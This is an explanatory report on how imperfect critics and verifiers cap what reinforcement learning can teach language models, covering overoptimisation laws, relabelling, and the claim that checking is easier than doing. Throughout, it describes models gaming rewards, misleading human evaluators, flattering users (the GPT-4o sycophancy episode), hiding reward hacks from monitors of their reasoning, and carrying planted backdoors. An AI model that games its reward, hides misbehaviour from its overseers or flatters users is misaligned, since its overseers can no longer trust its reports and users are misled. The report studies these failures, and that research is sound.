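# How the quality of the critic limits reinforcement learning, and when easy verification removes the limit

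## How a critic trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something outside the model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. They then usually learn to imitate worked examples of good answers. AI companies apply reinforcement learning after these stages. Unlike them, it gives the model only a score, without showing it what a good output looks like.

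Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is formally a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The critic, here, is whatever supplies the score, whether a person, another model, or an automatic check such as an answer key. A policy that learns only from scores learns to produce what its critic scores highly, so its work will be good only to the extent that the critic can tell good work from bad. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a critic might train a policy to do things the critic could not do itself.

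In this report, "critic" means whatever sets the reward. Older writing on reinforcement learning uses the word differently. In actor-critic algorithms, the critic is a value network, a second model that predicts, partway through an output, how much reward is still to come. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a "value critic" of this kind alongside a separate source of reward.

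### The loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, say a mathematics problem. The policy samples several outputs, and because sampling is random they differ. The critic scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with a baseline, typically an average, and the difference is the output's advantage: how much better or worse it did than the policy usually does on that prompt. Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ a little, in proportion to

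$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the policy gives that output, and $A$ the advantage. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The first sets how far to go, and a negative value reverses the direction. Then the loop starts again with the altered policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose online edition goes by the name RLHF Book, builds the whole family of algorithms from this one expression.

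The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and its relatives clip each update so that a single batch of scores cannot change the probability of an output very far. Algorithms without a value network usually give every token in an output the same advantage, so if a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the solution.

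### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on people's preferences. People are far too slow to score every output of a training run, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a reward model to predict them. They usually ask people which of two outputs is better, because people give inconsistent numbers when they rate outputs one at a time (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

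The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so a single task yields many comparisons. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that emits a single number $r$. Training treats the gap between two numbers as a prediction about people:

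$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If two outputs have the same score, a labeller should be equally likely to prefer either one. If their scores differ by one point, the labeller should prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the output the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing the loss raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the critic learns which outputs are better than others but not which are good enough.

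This critic was about as reliable as one more contract labeller. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The critic was also small, with 6 billion parameters compared with 175 billion for the largest policy it trained.

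Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same training process but replaces the human labeller with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose the better of two responses to a harmful prompt according to a written principle from a list of roughly ten. They trained a preference model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. Cost is part of RLAIF's appeal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI ranking as much cheaper and easier to scale than human ranking, and reports that early studies found benchmark results similar to or better than those from human feedback.

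Human and AI feedback differ in the kind of errors they contain, however. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and of AI feedback as the reverse. Noise is random error, which tends to average out over thousands of comparisons. Bias is systematic error, repeated whenever a certain kind of output appears, so training on more data from the same judge reinforces it. The description is a generalisation, since people have shared biases too, but the distinction is useful. Human judges are also still in use. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists choosing between outputs among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

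The third source does not use preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks whether an output is correct, and the policy earns a fixed reward if it is. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper Lambert co-wrote that describes a training recipe in detail. Its 29,946 prompts show what counted as verifiable at the time: 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, 7,500 harder ones, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a short program can test. For the grade-school problems, the verifier extracts the final number from the output and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, the clarity of the explanation or whether the problem was worth solving.

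Yin and colleagues write RLHF and RLVR as a single optimisation problem in which only the reward term changes. A run scored by crowd workers' preferences and a run scored by an answer key can use the same policy and update rule, so if one improves the model more than the other, the explanation probably lies in the critic and the tasks it can judge.

### The penalty for drifting

Left alone, the loop will chase the score wherever it leads. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, a frozen copy that serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

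$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, we sample outputs from the new policy, work out how many times more likely each one is now than under the reference policy that training started from, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If a prompt has two possible answers and training shifts their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The divergence is largest when the new policy often produces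 outputs that the reference policy would almost never have produced, such as strings of nonsense that a reward model scores highly.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from its starting point. The InstructGPT developers added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the critic's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the final RLVR run for the smaller *Tulu 3* model, a correct answer earned 10 points and $\beta$ was 0.05, so the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one would grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ if training reached that solution. Real runs stop long before that. At such settings, the penalty slows the policy's approach to whatever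 the critic accepts but hardly restricts where it would end up.

Many developers leave out the KL penalty when they train with verifiers. Lambert notes in the RLHF Book that KL penalties have become less common with the move to RLVR, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the term to encourage exploration. A developer who trusts the critic has less reason to limit how far training changes the policy.

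### One update, worked through

The advantage needs a baseline, and PPO gets one from a value network, typically a model about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become popular for training on reasoning tasks. The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in that project, and the group supplies its own baseline:

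$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives four answers, A to D, and only A is right. An accurate verifier scores them 1, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each wrong answer. The update makes A more likely and the others less likely.

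If the verifier also accepts B by mistake, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Answer | Correct? | Score from an accurate verifier | Advantage | Score when the verifier also accepts B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

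The update now reinforces the wrong answer exactly as much as the right one, because correctness affects the formula only through the score, and A and B have the same score. The mistake also reduces the reinforcement of A by more than two fifths.

If the verifier instead wrongly rejects A, all four answers score 0, and with no difference between the scores, the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens when the policy never samples a right answer, since a critic can only reward answers the policy has sampled. *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups and trains only on those with at least one accepted and one rejected answer.

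Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes on hard questions. If only one answer in a group of 64 earns a reward, its advantage is +7.94, compared with +1 for each rewarded answer when half the group succeeds. The extra weight is useful when the answer is correct, because a rare correct solution to a hard problem is worth learning from, but a lone wrong answer that the critic accepts gets the same weight. Lambert describes a proposal to remove the division, which would remove the extra weight in both cases.

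### Measuring the critic's mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a verifier errs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A perfect verifier scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) subtract the second from the first to get Youden's index, which is 0 for a verifier that does no better than chance. They argue that real verifiers almost always make some errors. Software tests cover only some of the cases a program will meet, so some faulty programs pass, and a checker may reject a correct solution in an unexpected form.

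The effect of a verifier's errors depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem one time in four, three quarters of the accepted answers are correct. If it solves a harder problem one time in a hundred, only about 8% of them are, so the same verifier mostly rewards wrong answers.

The effect is easiest to see without training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n outputs and the user keeps the one the critic scores highest. With a perfect verifier, a policy that is right a quarter of the time yields a correct answer 68% of the time with four draws and 99% with sixteen. If the imperfect verifier is used instead, and picks at random among the answers it accepts, the success rate levels off at 75% as the number of draws grows. In training, each update changes the policy that produces the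 next batch, so this single-round calculation cannot show whether errors in the score cap learning or only slow it.

This training method leaves three questions open. How far can a policy surpass the critic that scored it, given that the InstructGPT reward model was much smaller than the policy it trained and no more reliable than a contractor? In which kinds of work can a critic judge accurately enough that its mistakes stop mattering? If that work is mostly mathematics, code and the like, do the skills a policy learns there carry over to tasks such as choosing a research direction, which have no agreed test of success?

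## The view that the critic sets a ceiling

One answer to the question of how far a policy can surpass its critic is that it can never surpass the critic's judgement. Let $r(x,y)$ be the critic's score for output $y$ on prompt $x$, and let $q(x,y)$ be the output's true quality. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring output, so a policy trained to the limit will produce work of quality

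$$q(x,y^*), \qquad \text{where } y^* = \arg\max_y \, r(x,y).$$

This formula does not include the critic's own skill at the task. The limit comes from ranking errors, so a critic that ranked every pair of outputs correctly would impose no limit, even if it could not write a passable answer itself. Developers can also stop training early, so in practice the ceiling is the best true quality the policy reaches on its way to $y^*$, which may be well above the quality of $y^*$.

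Ranking errors by the critic limit the trained policy in three ways. In the mildest case, the critic cannot tell two outputs apart. Suppose a grader can judge whether a proof is complete and clearly written but cannot spot a subtle false step. It will give a sound proof and a subtly flawed one the same score if both are complete and clear. If the starting policy wrote the flawed proof three times as often as the sound one, the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective will do the same.

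If the critic gives the poorer output the higher score, the model gets worse the more it is trained. Length is the usual example. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that average users prefer longer answers, which they see as more thorough and trustworthy. A reward model trained on their choices will reward padding.

The policy may also find outputs that exploit the critic's mistakes. These can be so rare at the start of training that no test of the critic would include them. Suppose one output in a thousand gets a top score it does not deserve. This critic would look excellent on a test set of ordinary outputs, but a batch of 1,000 draws has a 63% chance of containing at least one undeserved top score, and a batch of 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Best-of-n sampling then selects such outputs, and reinforcement learning makes them common. Lambert gives the example of an early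 chat model that repeated the word "Javascript" over and over.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this effect from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy does earn higher scores from the critic, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer track what the developers wanted.

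### An experiment with a synthetic judge

Finding where true quality peaks takes a very large number of judgements, which are too expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth, and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining pairs to serve as critics. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each critic, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and measured the results with the gold model.

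On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the critic's score kept rising. For a critic with 12 million parameters, the paper prints the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Answer the critic scored highest | Critic's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
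| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared within the first ten draws, but the critic scored another answer higher as soon as there were more draws. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The last row also shows that the "gold" model can be wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

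### The two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how hard they had optimised by the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from the number of draws:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The researchers tried various formulas for the gold score and settled on two, with the starting policy's average score set to zero:

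$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the critic and take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $a$ is how much true quality increases per unit of distance at the start, and $b$ is how quickly the critic's errors reduce that gain. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

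The best-of-n gain peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where it is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

In a made-up example of best-of-n, two critics both have $a = 1$, but the better one has $b = 0.2$ and the other has $b = 0.25$.

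| Draws | Distance $d$ | True score, $b = 0.25$ | True score, $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | **1.00** | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With the weaker critic, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about the best of 147 draws. With the better critic, it peaks at 6.25 nats, after nearly ten times as many draws, and reaches 1.25, a quarter higher. The better critic already yields 1.20 at 147 draws, so the extra draws add only 0.05. A better critic therefore helps mainly by choosing better among the same candidates, and only a little by allowing more draws before the true score falls.

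The peak is more sensitive to $b$ under the reinforcement learning formula, because $b$ appears in an exponent in the expression for the peak. With $a = 1$, cutting $b$ by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises its height by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79.

The best-of-n formula passed a proper test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with up to 1,000 draws and then checked it against a new run with up to 60,000, where it still fitted. Fitted curves do not explain themselves, though, and the paper's account of why there is a peak at all is useful for the ceiling argument. Suppose the critic's score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. An output that scores above average is then also better than average, by the fraction

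$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of its lead. If quality and noise vary equally, a two-point lead in score means a one-point lead in quality. The policy gets less than the score promises, but a higher score still means better work, so noise of this kind cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike any the critic was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the critic learns that longer is better, and it goes on rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

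### What moved the peak, and what did not

Larger reward models were better critics. With reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as size increased. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over four times as much data raised the score substantially.

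At a given distance from the initial policy, the KL penalty raised the critic's score but not the gold score. The effect was like stopping training early, which a developer can do without adding a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

In the paper's comparison, a stronger policy did not exploit a weak critic faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level and gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between critic and gold scores was almost the same size. Two policy sizes are limited evidence, and both models were far weaker than today's. The paper warns that its laws may break down once a policy is capable enough to manipulate its critic deliberately.

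Even so, a critic with 12 million parameters improved policies hundreds of times its size before the decline began. This result fits the exact version of the ceiling argument, in which only ranking matters, and rules out the cruder idea that a policy can never become better than its critic at the task.

### Later work on the laws

Methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model, also hit the ceiling, so it does not depend on having an extra network that the policy can fool. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's outputs to human-written answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, the best-known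 flaw in preference data, changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible output has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The critic learns from $M$ comparisons, the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, and a share $p$ of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain in true quality then cannot exceed

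$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs and contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant compared outputs, and the expected best of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. This bound holds however the developers train the critic. It also gives them a stopping point, because letting the policy drift much further than $\log(pM)$ nats gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

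The ceiling rises without limit as comparisons are added, but very slowly. If every output is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-judge experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter judge, critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest critic, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak true score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues used neither human labels nor actual policy training, and they name both as next steps. Their reinforcement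 learning condition reweighted a fixed pool of outputs, so it could not find any output that the starting policy had not already produced.

### When the errors move out of sight

Real training lacks the gold score that was always available in these experiments, and the worry is that optimisation will concentrate a policy's errors where the critic does not detect them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this with human evaluators on a question-answering task and a programming task. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The study also trained models on a perfect reward, which they earned only by giving the correct answer or by writing a program that passed every unit test (an automatic check of the program's behaviour). Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or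 fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, so the models gave unconvincing ones and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

The comparison run is the half of the study that better supports the ceiling view. If those evaluators had supplied the reward, they would have given the more accurate models little credit for being more accurate, because they failed to notice improvements as well as errors.

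Something similar happened at Google with a critic that could see a model's reasoning. Current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

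Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the hacking was going away. But if a critic penalizes shortcuts that the model discusses openly, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop discussing them, and it can still take them. In a comparable run where the critic could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased anyway. The run was also small and was not used to train any production model. Developers can also put such pressure on reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic, and warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour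 look like an honest mistake.

Even the KL penalty can keep reward hacking from showing in a model's written reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments on reward hacking. With the penalty switched on, models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the penalty penalizes text the original model would rarely have written, such as an open plan to cheat, but barely penalizes ordinary-looking reasoning.

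### Repairing the critic with fresh labels

One objection is that developers can update the critic. They can collect outputs from the current policy, have people judge them, and train a new reward model on the results. If the policy has started repeating "Javascript", the labellers will give those outputs low ratings and the next critic will penalise the repetition.

Gao and colleagues estimated what this would be worth. Split the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout and that distances add up. Each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, so the total is

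$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Relabelling over $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final score. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, one round gives a true score of 1.36, two rounds give 2.30, four give 3.24 and eight give 4.19. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94 and requires twice as many reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes from this work that retraining slows overoptimisation but each further round helps less.

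That result holds for a fixed total distance. If the policy may travel further, each round can climb to its own peak. Under the same assumptions, eight rounds would then yield eight times 1.36, and there would be no ceiling. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. The doubtful assumption is that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. This requires the labels to be as reliable for the outputs of a much-improved policy as they were for the first ones, which a supporter of the ceiling view would deny.

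Aouad and colleagues' bound does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that someone chose the comparisons without knowing which outputs were good. Relabelling instead concentrates on what the current policy produces, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

The drawbacks are clearer. Each round needs new human judgements, since repeated passes over old ones achieved nothing in the 2022 experiments, and training has to wait for them or run on an outdated critic. Developers also need to know when to update the critic. As Lambert describes it, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the preference model it was optimised against. A bias that all the labellers share will be in both halves,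 though, so comparing the scores will not reveal it.

Fresh labels bring the reward model back into line with the people who supply them, but they don't correct those people's own mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This reward outweighed the main ones, and the model began to endorse almost anything. It encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The update had done well on standard benchmarks, and people who compared it with the old version preferred it. Some expert testers said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days after launch.

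## The view that checking is easier than doing

If only ranking errors limit a policy, how good the policy can get depends on how hard ranking is. If judging work took as much skill as producing it, a critic would start to misrank outputs when they were about as good as the best it could produce itself. If judging is much easier, the errors start only with better outputs, and the critic can be used to train a policy whose work is much better than the critic's own.

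Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across many kinds of work. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, though few could play in it. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers can judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes; otherwise, promotions and firings would be close to random. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applied the point to training. A critic for chess only has to identify the winner, and reinforcement learning on that signal works even if the critic understands nothing about strategy.

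His numerical example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Some of that agreement may also come from shared biases. Still, reviewers clearly learn something about a paper's quality with about a hundredth of the effort it took to write.

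Leike also gives the market for nutritional supplements as an example where the principle fails. Buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises, because testing it requires laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market.

### The analogy with NP

Computer scientists state this idea precisely using two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given a short piece of evidence, called a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, in which case some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

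Satisfiability is the standard example. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible settings, or about $10^{30}$. Checking one setting against 400 conditions takes 400 small steps. Good algorithms are much faster than trying every setting, but none is known to be fast on every such problem.

A critic for this task can therefore be a few lines of code, however capable the policy has to be. But the policy has to sample a correct setting before it can earn a reward, and on a hard problem random guessing would almost never find one. So even when easy checking removes the limit set by the critic's skill, learning is still limited by the policy's search.

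A good setting also proves only that a solution exists. Proving that no solution exists means ruling out all $10^{30}$ settings, and nobody knows a short certificate that does this in every case.

### The halting objection

Critics of the analogy call it circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy applies only where checking is already known to be easy. Checking can also be harder than doing. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints a word, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

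Defenders reply that the two jobs are unequal, because the producer writes one program of their choosing while the checker has to judge every program anyone could write. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't clearly do so, and ask for a simpler one or a proof that it stops.

Evidence of this kind can make checking much easier. Suppose someone has to check whether 8,633 is the product of exactly two primes. Without the factors, they must search for them, and the known methods are impractically slow for numbers hundreds of digits long. If they are given the factors, 89 and 97, they only need to multiply them and confirm that each is prime, which is fast even for very large numbers.

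Checking never has to be harder than producing if the checker may choose what counts as evidence, because the checker can then ignore the evidence and run the producer's own method. This general argument is of little use to a human judging a much stronger model, because the human cannot run the model's method.

An evaluator that rejects unclear work also rejects some correct work. Leike imagines a model that reliably intuits that some number is prime but can give no evidence for it. The evaluator has to reject any code that relies on the intuition, even when the intuition is right. This keeps the critic's false-positive rate low but also lowers its true-positive rate. Such a critic will train the policy to do the best work that comes with evidence the critic can follow, which may be worse than the best work the policy could do.

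The objection's point about adversaries applies most directly to training. A reviewer who can judge an honest programmer's code may fail with code whose author wants it to look safe, because that author can search for the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Reinforcement learning produces the same pressure without any intent, since each update favours whatever the critic overrates. Leike himself makes an exception for adversaries to the claim that checking is easier than doing. Go programs that beat every human still lose to simple exploits. Someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a reviewer unfamiliar with the technique would miss.

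### When checking costs more than doing

Checking becomes difficult when a claim has to hold for every possible input. An attacker can show that software is insecure by finding one input that breaks it, but a checker can show that it is secure only by establishing that no such input exists. A program that reads just 16 bytes has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a negligible share of them, and certainty requires a proof.

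One reply is to apply the principle again, to checking itself. Finding a security hole is hard, but confirming a reported one is easy, especially if the report names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. Proposals for AI-assisted critics rely on this. The approach works for every fault that somebody finds and can explain, but an evaluator who has fixed each reported fault still does not know whether others remain. Experience also provides little evidence of how common undetectable faults are, since evaluators would not have noticed them.

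Engineers often avoid difficult checks by restricting what people may submit. Many websites do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code used to write web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. They offer a simpler format that cannot express the harmful parts. A developer can likewise reward a policy only for outputs in an easily checked form, but loses whatever that form cannot express.

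Other checks take a long time however skilled the evaluator is. Leike discusses a model that designs drugs by predicting human biology in ways it cannot explain. Evaluators would have to rely on human trials, which miss side effects that appear slowly. Any claim that an action will do more good than harm over decades is hard to check for the same reason, because training the policy requires a score long before the consequences are known.

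Sometimes an evaluator cannot even look at immediate results. People usually check code by running it, but that is dangerous when the code may contain an attack. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### Eliciting what the model already knows

A policy may also surpass a critic that judges badly, because pretraining may have given the policy knowledge that the critic lacks. The critic's feedback then only has to steer the policy towards using that knowledge.

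Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the unreliable human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

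$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

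Students recovered only roughly 10% on reward modelling, which here meant predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer. This task is the closest to the present question, because a reward model that surpassed its labellers could serve as a better critic than they are.

A student can become more accurate than its teacher because it can't learn to reproduce the teacher's unpredictable mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and errs at random 30% of the time. The correct answer is still the more common label for every kind of question, so a student that learns the general pattern will be more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher instead errs on every question containing a double negative, the student can learn that pattern too and will copy the mistake. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a version of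 this for a simplified setting, where the student's gain depends on how badly it fits the teacher's labels, and a student that fit them perfectly would gain nothing.

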